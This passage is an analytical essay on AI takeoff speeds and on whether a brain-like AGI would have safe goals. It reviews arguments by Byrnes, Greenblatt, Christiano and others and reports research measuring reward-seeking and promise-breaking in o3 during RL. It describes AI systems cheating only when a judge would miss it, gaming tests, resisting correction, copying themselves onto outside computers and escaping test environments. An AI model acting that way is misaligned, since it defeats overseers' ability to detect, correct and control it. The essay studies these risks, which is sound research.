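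Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where ability comes from. Hanson thought it comes mostly from a large accumulation of knowledge and specialised methods that many people produce and share, so a single project could hardly get ahead of everybody else in all of them. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how to think could matter more, because a mind that had them could acquire the knowledge and methods for itself.

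LLMs provide some support for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models get most of their ability from content that people had already written, as Hanson would have expected. But a fairly simple network learned that content without anyone having to organise it or enter it by hand, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

A non-LLM system would still have to get its knowledge from somewhere. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI could improve very quickly by reading the internet. Grace objected that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so reading it couldn't cause a jump afterwards. A member of her group replied that a less intelligent system might be unable to read at all, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read arrives so suddenly.

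### How much depends on the returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute more exact by treating it as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

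Yudkowsky did not mean that intelligence behaves like uranium. His point was that small differences in returns can produce enormous differences in speed, and that Fermi could work safely because he had calculated the returns beforehand. Nobody can do that calculation for AI. Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- In a "fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that tries to improve itself soon stops getting anywhere.
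- In "combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the world's research and economic growth accelerates, but no single AI gets far ahead. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "explosion", an AI reinvests its gains almost at once, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to hardware that already exists.

The explosion depends on spare hardware, so the computing estimates in the previous section also bear on takeoff speed. An AI that runs on ten chips could expand a thousandfold by renting 10,000. An AI whose first version already filled one of the world's largest data centres would have to wait for new chip factories before it could expand that much.

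Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving the brain does not seem to have become exponentially harder. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even the full version is about how hard it was for evolution to improve brains, and engineers might find different steps easy or difficult.

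### A worse version comes first

Paul Christiano sided with Hanson in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He mainly argued that a slightly worse version of any valuable technology is usually easier to make than the full version, so if many people are trying to build the technology, somebody will make the worse version first. A weaker AI should therefore already be changing the world before anyone builds one powerful enough to overwhelm it. Christiano's slow takeoff would still seem very fast to most people, and it would bring large effects earlier than a sudden takeoff would.

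To make the claim testable, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, closer to the present rate, doubling takes 23 years.

History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looked for exceptions, meaning times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. In 12,000 years, it found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that long ago are little better than guesses.

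Economic output is an imperfect measure of how fast an AI is improving. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but remains a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative, when output rises suddenly. A non-LLM system that spent years in a laboratory could produce the same sudden rise.

In a 2021 reply to the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions come first but denied that their effects are proportionate to how good they are. He wrote that an almost critical reactor did precede the first critical one, by about an hour. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but nowhere near a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

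Christiano had already argued in the essay that the gap between chimpanzees and humans showed little about how AI would develop, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way that engineers select technology. Yudkowsky answered that the gap still shows that a small change to a brain can open up an enormous range of abilities all at once.

Neither of them was certain. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. When a reader suggested that an algorithm might suddenly make a whole class of problems far easier, Christiano replied that he knew of no case where this had had significant economic effects, and that even one such case would make him more sympathetic to the fast view.

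Christiano's view predicted that weaker AI would attract a lot of money, and the huge investment in LLMs has since supported it. Greenblatt thinks this evidence should move the odds towards a slower takeoff by about two to one. I expect it to count for less for non-LLM systems, because LLMs are not early versions of them. Christiano's argument also requires that many people are trying to build the technology and that worse versions of it are useful. Both are true of LLMs. AMI Labs and Ineffable have given non-LLM research serious money, but whether half-finished versions of their systems would be useful depends on how those systems learn.

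### How often technologies jump

Technology usually progresses gradually, but it sometimes jumps. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* draws on a study of past discontinuities that Grace led at AI Impacts. Her team looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons.

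Ten events in 37 trends is a rate of 27 percent, which overstates the chance that a new technology will jump, because the team deliberately looked at trends in which people already suspected a jump. Most of the trends also cover many decades, so jumps were rare in any particular year. The size of a jump also depends on the measure. An atomic bomb released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but the project that built it was so expensive that the jump in energy per dollar was far smaller.

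The count is also too low because the team ignored jumps worth less than ten years of earlier progress. In AI, a much smaller jump could be decisive. Greenblatt considers a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, which he equates to perhaps 400 times more computing power. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he gave such a jump a 10 percent chance before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any point before very powerful ASI. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility.

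### Thirty person-years

Byrnes expects the new method to be hard to find and develop. But once it first does something impressive, he guesses that reaching ASI would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and development, and 0 to 2 calendar years. By his reading, *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years, with AIs doing most of the work.

His two ranges are consistent only for some team sizes. Fifteen people would need two years to do 30 person-years of work, and five people would need six. A company with 300 researchers could in theory finish in five weeks, though research doesn't divide up that neatly. The upper end of his estimate therefore fits a well-funded start-up better than a small group in a basement, unless the group can hand much of the work to LLM agents.

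The builders would also have to wait for training runs. At 58 days per run, the previous section's figure for ten H100 chips, a group could complete only about twelve consecutive runs in two years. Byrnes expects shorter runs, because researchers will have found ways to speed up the method while it is still unimpressive. His lower estimate is zero because he thinks the first training run to become impressive might also be the first to reach ASI, possibly in the same week.

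These figures are easier to believe because Byrnes does not require a new ASI to know everything from the start. It might need a day of reading and experimenting to surpass experts on cryptocurrency. Discoveries that depend on slow experiments in the physical world would take longer.

People could decide to go more slowly. Byrnes thinks this would require one group to be far ahead and keep its algorithms secret, so that it could use its lead for testing. Even then, he expects the group would gain months, not years.

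### Why early versions might look useless

An LLM is useful long before it is very capable, because it starts by copying people who already know how to write and program. AlphaZero had nobody to copy, so early in its training it played too badly to be a useful opponent. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to develop as AlphaZero did. He argues that anything that could stop it from reaching ASI would also stop it from using language and doing original intellectual work, so it would not look impressive until nearly all the obstacles were gone.

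He offers Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that people do not learn mainly by copying. Children created it without a grammatical language to imitate, whereas an LLM trained without any grammatical language would never start producing it. The example supports his distinction between the two kinds of learning, but it doesn't show how long a brain-like system would spend at intermediate levels, and children are useful to their families at those levels, well before they are geniuses.

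Byrnes's argument also depends on what else is available. A new method will get little attention until it can do something that LLMs can't, and LLMs have improved a great deal since he wrote the essay. A system that could reason like a good student would have astonished everybody in 2015. Now it would look like a slow and expensive substitute for a chatbot. As LLMs get better, a non-LLM system has to get closer to ASI before anyone is impressed, which leaves less time to react afterwards. (It also has less far to go to get from the best existing AI to ASI, so the jump would be smaller from the world's point of view.)

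A new method could still find customers in areas where LLMs are weak. Byrnes accepts that early versions might make money in robotics, but he doubts this would persuade many people that they were seeing the beginnings of AGI. He compares these early versions to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters but that most people ignore.

He seems to have underestimated how interested investors would be. AMI Labs and Ineffable raised their money before they had shown anything comparable to a leading LLM. People may therefore have years of warning that somebody is trying to build a powerful non-LLM system, but they could have very little warning that one is about to work, especially if the company says as little as Ineffable does.

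### Naming the bottleneck

A common objection to Byrnes is that an AI's advantages over people could appear before it reached human level. Progress would then be gradual, because developers could compensate for an inferior system's weaknesses by running it faster or making thousands of copies. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every advantage. He argues that slow progress would require a problem that lets a system become impressive but keeps it below ASI even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He adds that if researchers understood the brain in outline but got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

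Greenblatt expects the 1,000-fold inefficiency described in the previous section to take years to remove. He also doubts that a method is quick to develop just because it is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but developing them took many years of research.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations, each difficult to discover. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive, or no better than an unskilled worker, and would need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes thinks a system missing any essential part would not yet be impressive, and the commenter asked why. Most of the work might come before the first impressive result, but it is equally plausible that a lot of work comes both before and after.

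Greenblatt also expects developers to mix imitation into the new method. Human brains don't learn by imitation the way LLMs do, but a brain-like system might work better if its developers also trained it on the best human data, with more computation than GPT-4 used. The combined system would be useful earlier, and at a lower level of ability, so it would take longer to pass through the human range.

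Byrnes thinks that imitation would hinder learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. Byrnes suspects she would learn less well if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations. He considers predicting what Bob would say a useful but different skill. Greenblatt replied that the label doesn't matter, because if human data helps the system at all, it should make the system's progress through the range of human ability smoother.

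I find Greenblatt more convincing about what companies would do, since they already have the data and would certainly try using it. But a mixture that got most of its competence from human text would count as an LLM under the sorting rule. It would make takeoff smoother partly because the early, visible stages would then fall in the LLM category. A developer who found that imitation did not help could still produce a sudden jump.

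Byrnes's question is fair, and his critics have given plausible answers, though none has shown that the bottleneck they propose would last for years. Byrnes hasn't shown that the remaining work would be small either, and his case for that rests on his belief in a simple core.

### The evidence from chess and Go

Board games provide the best record of machines passing human ability without relying on human text. Byrnes uses AlphaZero to argue that reaching the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going far beyond it takes very little more.

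Greenblatt points out that computers as a whole spent many years in the range of human ability. In chess, the program Mac Hack won a tournament game against a human in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go, programs that used human games and hand-written rules also became quite good before AlphaGo. AlphaGo itself improved much faster, beating the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

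Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that the comparison suggests something quite unlike a brain in a box, because LLMs would first automate a large part of human work, and then a new paradigm would overtake the best people within a year or two. The new paradigm would use vast computing resources, just as AlphaGo came from a rich company with plenty of chips.

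Greenblatt also estimated how much extra computation a game-playing system needs to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. He measured skill in standard deviations (SD) above the median human player. He put a skilled player at about 2 SD and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, or 3 SD above the best human. The difference is 5.5 SD. If skill rises by s SD each time computation increases tenfold, the system needs

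10^(5.5/s)

times as much computation. Greenblatt thinks that s was perhaps 2 to 4 for AlphaZero. That gives a factor of about 24 to 560, somewhat wider than his own rounded range of 30 to 300. For AI that is matching top humans in general, he expects s to be about 1.2, which raises the factor to 38,000.

The table converts these factors into costs at the previous section's prices, assuming the method itself does not improve in the meantime. One column starts from Byrnes's budget for human-level AGI, and the other from Greenblatt's wasteful first version.

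| SD gained per tenfold computation | Extra computation needed | Cost if human level costs $28,000 | Cost if human level costs $420 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | $660,000 | $10 billion |
| 2 | 560 times | $16 million | $240 billion |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | $1.1 billion | $16 trillion |

If a human-level system is cheap, a rich company that can rent enough existing chips could afford even the largest factor. If it costs $420 million, only the smallest factor looks affordable, and the builders would have to wait for better methods or more hardware to reach the others. A cheap first system therefore makes a sharp takeoff much more likely, whichever estimate of s is right. The basement group could pay for the top row and perhaps the middle one, but it would need a wealthy backer for the bottom one.

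The fastest figures come from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play. Its Elo rating rose from 2400 to 4000 between hours 15 and 40. (Elo is a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game.) According to Greenblatt, 2400 is about the level of the thousandth-best human, and 4000 is somewhat better than the best. With a difference of D points, the stronger player's expected score is

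1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a gap of 1,600 points means losing about one game in 10,000. The system got through that gap in 25 hours, with a little under three times as much computation as it had used by hour 15. Greenblatt equates the gain to about 1.9 SD, or more than 4 SD per tenfold increase.

Greenblatt warns that this makes progress look faster than it was. Developers choose a network's size and training schedule with the end of the run in mind. A smaller network trained only to reach 2400 could probably have done it with less than 15 hours' worth of computation, so reaching 4000 took more than three times the computation needed to reach 2400. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach both levels. Greenblatt also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, moved through the human range considerably more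 slowly.

Go also suits this kind of learning far better than most real work. The slower rate of 1.2 SD is more relevant to general ability, but Greenblatt extrapolated it from how LLMs and other existing systems improve. He accepts that a different method could have a different rate. He can imagine 4 to 6 SD per tenfold increase by the time of AGI, partly because he thinks making a human brain ten times larger might add about 4 SD of IQ once it had adapted. At 6 SD, the whole climb would take only an eightfold increase.

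### What evolution's route suggests

Evolution can't plan ahead, so each step towards the human brain had to be useful when it appeared. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* took this as a reason to expect gradual progress. The commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful innovations, so researchers who have found only some of them should already have something that works. The argument isn't decisive because, as the commenter admitted, one innovation might still account for most of the benefit.

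Another commenter replied with the example of the modern steam engine, which engineers developed from simpler machines that all worked. But someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise discover its parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved, and the last part they find might be the one the others depend on. The same commenter thought that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental insights. Larger brains required new genes to supply them with blood and protect them from cancer, while a researcher could enlarge an AI system by changing one number and buying more chips.

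The reply is strongest against the expectation that AI progress will retrace evolution step by step. It is weaker when applied to researchers who test many designs and keep whatever improves performance, as most AI researchers do. Like evolution, they make small changes, and they would tend to find similar partly useful designs. A sudden jump is therefore more likely if the breakthrough comes from neuroscience than from trial and error with machine learning, whether by humans or LLM agents.

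### Probabilities for the speed of takeoff

A forecast has to account for the cost of the training run. A cheap system leaves much more room for rapid expansion, and Byrnes derives both low cost and high speed from the same simple core. The table takes its probabilities for the size of the run from the previous section. The chance of ASI within three months of the first impressive result is a judgement based on the arguments above.

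| Training computation for the first non-LLM AGI | Probability | Chance of ASI within three months | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10²³ FLOP | 15% | 40% | 6 points |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 35% | 15% | 5 points |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% | 8% | 4 points |

The total probability for less than three months is about 15 percent. Another 40 percent seems reasonable for three months to two years, which leaves 45 percent for anything slower. The middle range gets a large share because existing data centres and LLM agents could both speed up a promising method, even one with real bottlenecks. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

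If a non-LLM system reaches AGI, the estimate here is only a 6 percent chance that it both needs little computing power and has a very sharp takeoff. Greenblatt gives 3 percent to a stricter event, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He added that he would give a slightly higher number in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who think it more likely.

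A reader who shares Byrnes's view of the cortex might instead assign probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to the three training costs. If the chances in each row stay the same, the probability of a takeoff within three months rises from 15 to 26 percent. It would rise further if the reader also accepted his estimate of 30 person-years, because the 40 percent in the top row allows for the possibility that Greenblatt's bottlenecks apply even to a cheap system.

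## Judging whether its goals would be safe

A takeoff lasting a few months would give the builders hardly any time to find out what their system was trying to do, so a lot would depend on the goals it acquired by default. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that unless somebody comes up with new technical ideas, a brain-like AGI would pursue its goals with no concern for whether people, including its programmers, live or die.

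Many researchers find this hard to believe, because the AIs they use every day seem fairly nice. Byrnes agrees that LLMs are mostly nice, or at least were before companies trained them heavily with RL. But he thinks they are nice because of how they learned, and that a system that learned differently would not be.

### Learning about people without copying them

Pretraining directly turns an LLM's observations of what people wrote into a tendency to write the same things. Byrnes thinks brains have no such mechanism. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to. People imitate each other a great deal, but selectively. They are more likely to start skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

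According to Byrnes, an LLM takes a competent action mainly because a person in a similar situation would have written something similar, and it picks up human habits and wishes along with the behaviour. He says a brain-like AGI would take such an action because it is part of a plan that scores well, based ultimately on the rewards the AGI has received.

Byrnes's main example is a man called Ahmed, who is standing in a queue. An observer with no social instincts can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. The observer might then queue too, but only if it already wanted ice cream. Watching Ahmed doesn't make it want to be like him or to see him happy. Most people do have reactions of this kind, such as pity if Ahmed looks sad, because humans have innate social drives. Byrnes thinks these drives are so familiar that people mistake them for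 a natural result of intelligence.

Understanding other people's feelings is not enough to make someone care about them, since a hunter can understand what an animal wants and still kill it. Byrnes also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking it.

The argument is convincing, because knowing what people value is different from valuing it. But an AI that is indifferent to people isn't necessarily dangerous, just as a chess program is indifferent to people and harms nobody. An indifferent AI becomes dangerous when it also has strong preferences about how the world turns out long after it acts, since more power and resources would help it satisfy almost any such preference. Byrnes expects an ASI to have some preferences of this kind, because a system without them would not get ambitious things done.

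### How such a system would choose its actions

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a form of actor-critic, model-based RL. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games without being given the rules. Such a system works roughly as follows.

1. The actor proposes possible plans.
2. A learned world model predicts what would follow from each plan.
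3. The critic, which is also learned, estimates how much reward the resulting situation would eventually bring.
4. The system carries out the first step of the plan with the best score.
5. The reward function, which the programmers wrote, supplies the actual reward, and the critic adjusts.

The score of a plan with n steps is

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿV(sₙ),

where each r̂ is a predicted reward, V(sₙ) is the critic's estimate of everything that comes after the final situation sₙ, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After an action has taken the system from situation s to situation s′ and earned a real reward r, the critic changes its estimate:

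V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α controls the size of the change. The programmers' reward function supplies r, which appears only in the second formula. The system picks its plans using learned estimates, and the real reward corrects them afterwards.

Silver's planned superlearner and Sutton's OaK design both fit this description fairly well. LeCun's JEPA planner fits it less well because it looks for actions that lead to a goal someone has given it, so its goals need not come from a long history of rewards. Byrnes's argument therefore applies less strongly to it.

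### Rewards satisfied to the letter

Programs trained by RL have a long record of earning reward in ways nobody intended. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat got a high score without racing properly. A system rewarded for code that passes its tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

Such stories once dominated discussions of AI safety, but LLMs made them seem dated. An LLM asked to help make paperclips responds much as a helpful person would, because it has learned what people usually mean. Byrnes still worries about literal readings, because a reward function for brain-like AGI would be computer code, which would shape the system's desires whatever its programmers intended. A planner like LeCun's would have a milder form of the problem. For example, a robot asked to make a kitchen match a picture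 of a tidy one might put the dirty dishes in a cupboard.

An obvious remedy is to have a trained model judge the behaviour, as companies already do with LLMs. Byrnes answers that the judge can reward only what it detects, so its verdicts can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". In a made-up example where cheating gains 1 point, getting caught loses 10, and the judge catches 95 percent of cheating, a system that cheats only in ways the judge misses still gains 1 point each time.

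- A system that always cheats earns 1 − 0.95 × 10 = −8.5 points per opportunity.
- A system that never cheats earns 0.
- A system that cheats only in the 5 percent of cases that the judge would miss earns 0.05.

Better detection shrinks the advantage of selective cheating, but selective cheating still scores higher than honesty unless the judge catches every cheat. An advantage of 0.05 points is tiny, however. The system would have to reliably recognise safe opportunities to cheat, and if honesty had already become a habit, it might never discover the advantage during training. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for a system that plans ahead well enough to notice such opportunities without first finding them by chance, which is the kind he expects.

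Optimizing an LLM too hard against a trained judge usually makes it produce nonsense. Byrnes imagines an objector saying that the model would start printing "bean bean bean", which is harmless. He replies that companies train LLMs only lightly on human approval, which is enough because pretraining has already made them capable. A brain-like AGI would get all its behaviour from RL, so light training would leave it unable to do anything useful. He expects heavy training, combined with an RL method that works in the open world, to produce a capable agent with strange goals.

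### Plans the critic has never scored

Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee good goals, because the system plans with its critic, and the critic may be wrong about situations unlike any it has learned from. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a standard example, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

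Byrnes thinks that people who work on LLMs overestimate how often this will matter. They picture a system that finishes training before release, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning. If it tried something new and the result was bad, the real reward would immediately correct the critic. He makes two exceptions.

- Some actions are irreversible. If the critic gives a high score to copying the system onto outside computers, or to editing the reward function, the correction comes too late.
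- A system can avoid experiences that would change it. People refuse addictive drugs because they can foresee that they would come to want them.

The drug example suggests that a system might protect the values it acquires first. This would be reassuring if those values were decent and the reward was badly designed, but a system with bad values might also resist its programmers' attempts to fix it.

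### A system that keeps changing

A brain-like AGI would change as it worked, inventing new concepts and noticing new options. Byrnes points out that it could therefore have good intentions at one point and lose them later.

One proposed solution is to have weaker, trusted AIs supervise stronger ones. Byrnes considers LLMs trustworthy enough for the job but doubts that they are competent enough, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. He also argues that a supervisor would have to learn the stronger system's new concepts to judge them, which might change the supervisor's own goals in the same way. He adds that spot checks would not work. If an AI had spent six months developing a new company's strategy, a supervisor that looked at one decision in a thousand would lack the background to judge it.

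The last objection is partly about cost. A supervisor that had followed the company from the beginning would have the background, and if Byrnes is right about how little hardware these systems need, it would be cheap to run a second one as the supervisor. But the second system would be no more trustworthy than the first. LLM supervisors are more promising than when he wrote, because LLMs have become much more competent, but the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 were also LLMs.

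Supervisors might also have no written reasoning to read. Written reasoning is an incomplete guide even in LLMs. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 for attempts to please the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. The models wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of the transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. If a system had no written reasoning, supervisors would have to interpret its internal activity directly. The actor-critic design gives them one small advantage, because the critic gives any plan a numerical score. If supervisors could translate descriptions of unpleasant plans into the system's internal code, they could feed them to the critic and see which ones score well.

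### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with RL does not necessarily want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Such a robot could earn a lot of reward without having any concept of it, and it would keep picking up trash even if somebody offered it a button that delivered unlimited reward.

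Turner's claim counts against the idea that every RL system will end up trying to seize control of its own reward. It is less reassuring about a system like MuZero, whose critic learns specifically to predict reward and whose planner searches for whatever the critic scores highly. Byrnes also distinguishes the reward function from the goals the system ends up with. He expects training to bring those goals closer to the reward function in situations the system has experienced, and new situations to make them diverge, usually for the worse.

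In 2023 Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, published a reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and ended up with people who use contraception and eat ice cream. Pope objected that evolution never trained anyone's desires directly. It shaped the brain's reward system, and people's desires come from what that system rewards during their lives. People like ice cream because eating it was rewarding, so nothing went wrong with how their desires generalised. For AI developers, the lesson would be the ordinary one that they should not reward things they don't want.

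Byrnes accepts much of this. He also thinks evolution is the wrong comparison, because future programmers will write the reward function themselves, whereas evolution could influence behaviour only through the drives it built in. This leaves one uncertain step between design and behaviour instead of two. He and Pope disagree about how hard the remaining step is. Avoiding rewards for bad behaviour is simple in a board game, where the program can track everything that happens, but much harder when the bad behaviour is deceiving whoever gives the rewards.

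Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds, almost all of them alien to us. He argued that realistic training reaches only a small part of that space, and that systems which learn from human data end up relatively human-like. He may well be right about LLMs, but a system that learned without human text would get little of this benefit.

### Mixing in human data

Developers could try to keep that benefit by adding human data to the new method. Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, expects them to use LLMs as components if something like MuZero makes a comeback. He also thinks several safety methods would carry over directly, including training on human feedback, tools for interpreting a network's internal activity, and measures to contain an untrusted system.

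How much this helps depends on how the system uses the human data. If the data trains the world model, the system gets better at predicting people but no more inclined to treat them well, as in the Ahmed example. If an LLM interprets instructions or judges results, the system is less likely to take a request too literally, but it still has a reason to fool the judge. The system acquires human habits directly only if human data shapes its actions, and a system that gets most of its competence that way counts as an LLM under the sorting rule. Mixed designs could therefore lower the risk from non-LLM systems partly because some of the safest ones would be counted as LLMs instead.

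The habits might not last, either. Byrnes describes three stages of LLM training. The first, pretraining on internet text, produces mostly sincere niceness, because most people in that text who behave nicely do not turn on others when circumstances change. The second, training on human approval, removes a lot of rude or incoherent behaviour but can't separate sincere niceness from treacherous niceness, because the two look identical, so most of the niceness remains sincere. The third, RL on tasks with checkable answers, selects for success by any means, which he expects to increase the treacherous share. A mixed system that needed a lot of RL to surpass human ability would face the same pressure.

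### Human social drives as a remedy

Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because most people care about others and follow norms even when nobody is watching, although he thinks the human brain is an RL system of roughly the kind he fears. So some reward function must be able to produce compassion in a powerful learner. He guesses that the human genome does this with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code, and much of his research aims to find out what those lines are.

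Byrnes suspects that the key is what the reward function depends on. Most RL uses what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on what the system does and what happens in the world. Such rewards give a system an incentive to avoid getting caught misbehaving. The brain's social rewards seem to depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, a person can feel ashamed of a secret that no one will ever discover. In essays from November 2025, Byrnes described a "sympathy reward", which makes it pleasant to think of someone as happy and painful to think of them as suffering, and an "approval reward", which does something similar for what others think of us. He followed these in December 2025 with the post "We need a field of Reward Function Design".

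Kind people are good evidence that such rewards are possible, but human kindness is a limited precedent. It developed among people of roughly equal power who needed each other, and people have often stopped sympathising with those they wanted to exploit. Psychopaths show that a brain can be intelligent without the drives that make people kind. Those drives might also fail in an AI that could think of many more ways round them than any person can.

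A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* raised a related difficulty. An AI with an aversion to killing people might build a successor that lacks the aversion, just as someone who is disgusted by picking up insects may be quite happy to build a machine that does it. Byrnes replied that other preferences do carry over to successors, and he gave an example that he wasn't proposing as a plan. If an AI wants a person to have power eventually, its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later. But if it wants the person to remain in power the whole time, it has a reason to accept correction throughout and to build successors that do the same.

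He also thinks developers have more than one acceptable target. An ASI would not need perfect values if it were content to hand its power to some person or institution, or to set up a long period of human deliberation and accept the result. This makes the problem easier than if the outcome depended entirely on the AI's own preferences about the future. But by his own account, nobody knows what reward function to write. A team with a working AGI and little time might use whichever one makes the system perform best.

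### Evidence from RL on LLMs

Nobody can yet test Byrnes's argument on a brain-like AGI, but researchers can observe how an LLM's behaviour changes as RL takes up more of its training. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is different from exploiting a flaw in the reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat in CoastRunners exploited a flaw without any concept of reward, and that a model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice is seeking reward even though it behaves perfectly.

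Good behaviour alone can't reveal a reward-seeker, so the researchers changed what the models believed.

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader prefers one thing and that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
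3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

If the copies' behavior differs in line with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader. The documents had to mention both the grader and users because a model told only about the grader may reasonably assume that users want the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. In a short programming test, the method identified the right party each time.

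They then applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
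|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Early in the run, the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it). Later, it multiplied those odds by 68. In tests of programming style, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks, its average tendency to side with the grader across 14 sets of tasks also grew. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results changed little during training.

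The result is strong evidence about one training run, but the style trend varied between tasks, and most of the tests involved programming, where RL is heaviest. The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The difference might come from the amount or variety of RL, or from details of the replication.

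Researchers are also trying to explain why RL makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. Such measurements would let people test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

One such argument is that variety in training matters. In a toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and a simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Say training is divided equally among N environments. In each of them, a trick that works only there starts with probability q. Reasoning about what the grader wants starts with a smaller probability p, but it works everywhere. In basic forms of RL, a successful strategy that is still rare grows at a rate proportional to the square of its probability,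 so it needs a time proportional to 1/p to become common. The local trick gets only one Nth of the training and needs N/q. Reasoning about the grader therefore wins if

N > q/p.

If it starts out 1,000 times rarer than the tricks, it overtakes them once there are more than 1,000 environments. The main assumption, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL*, is that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

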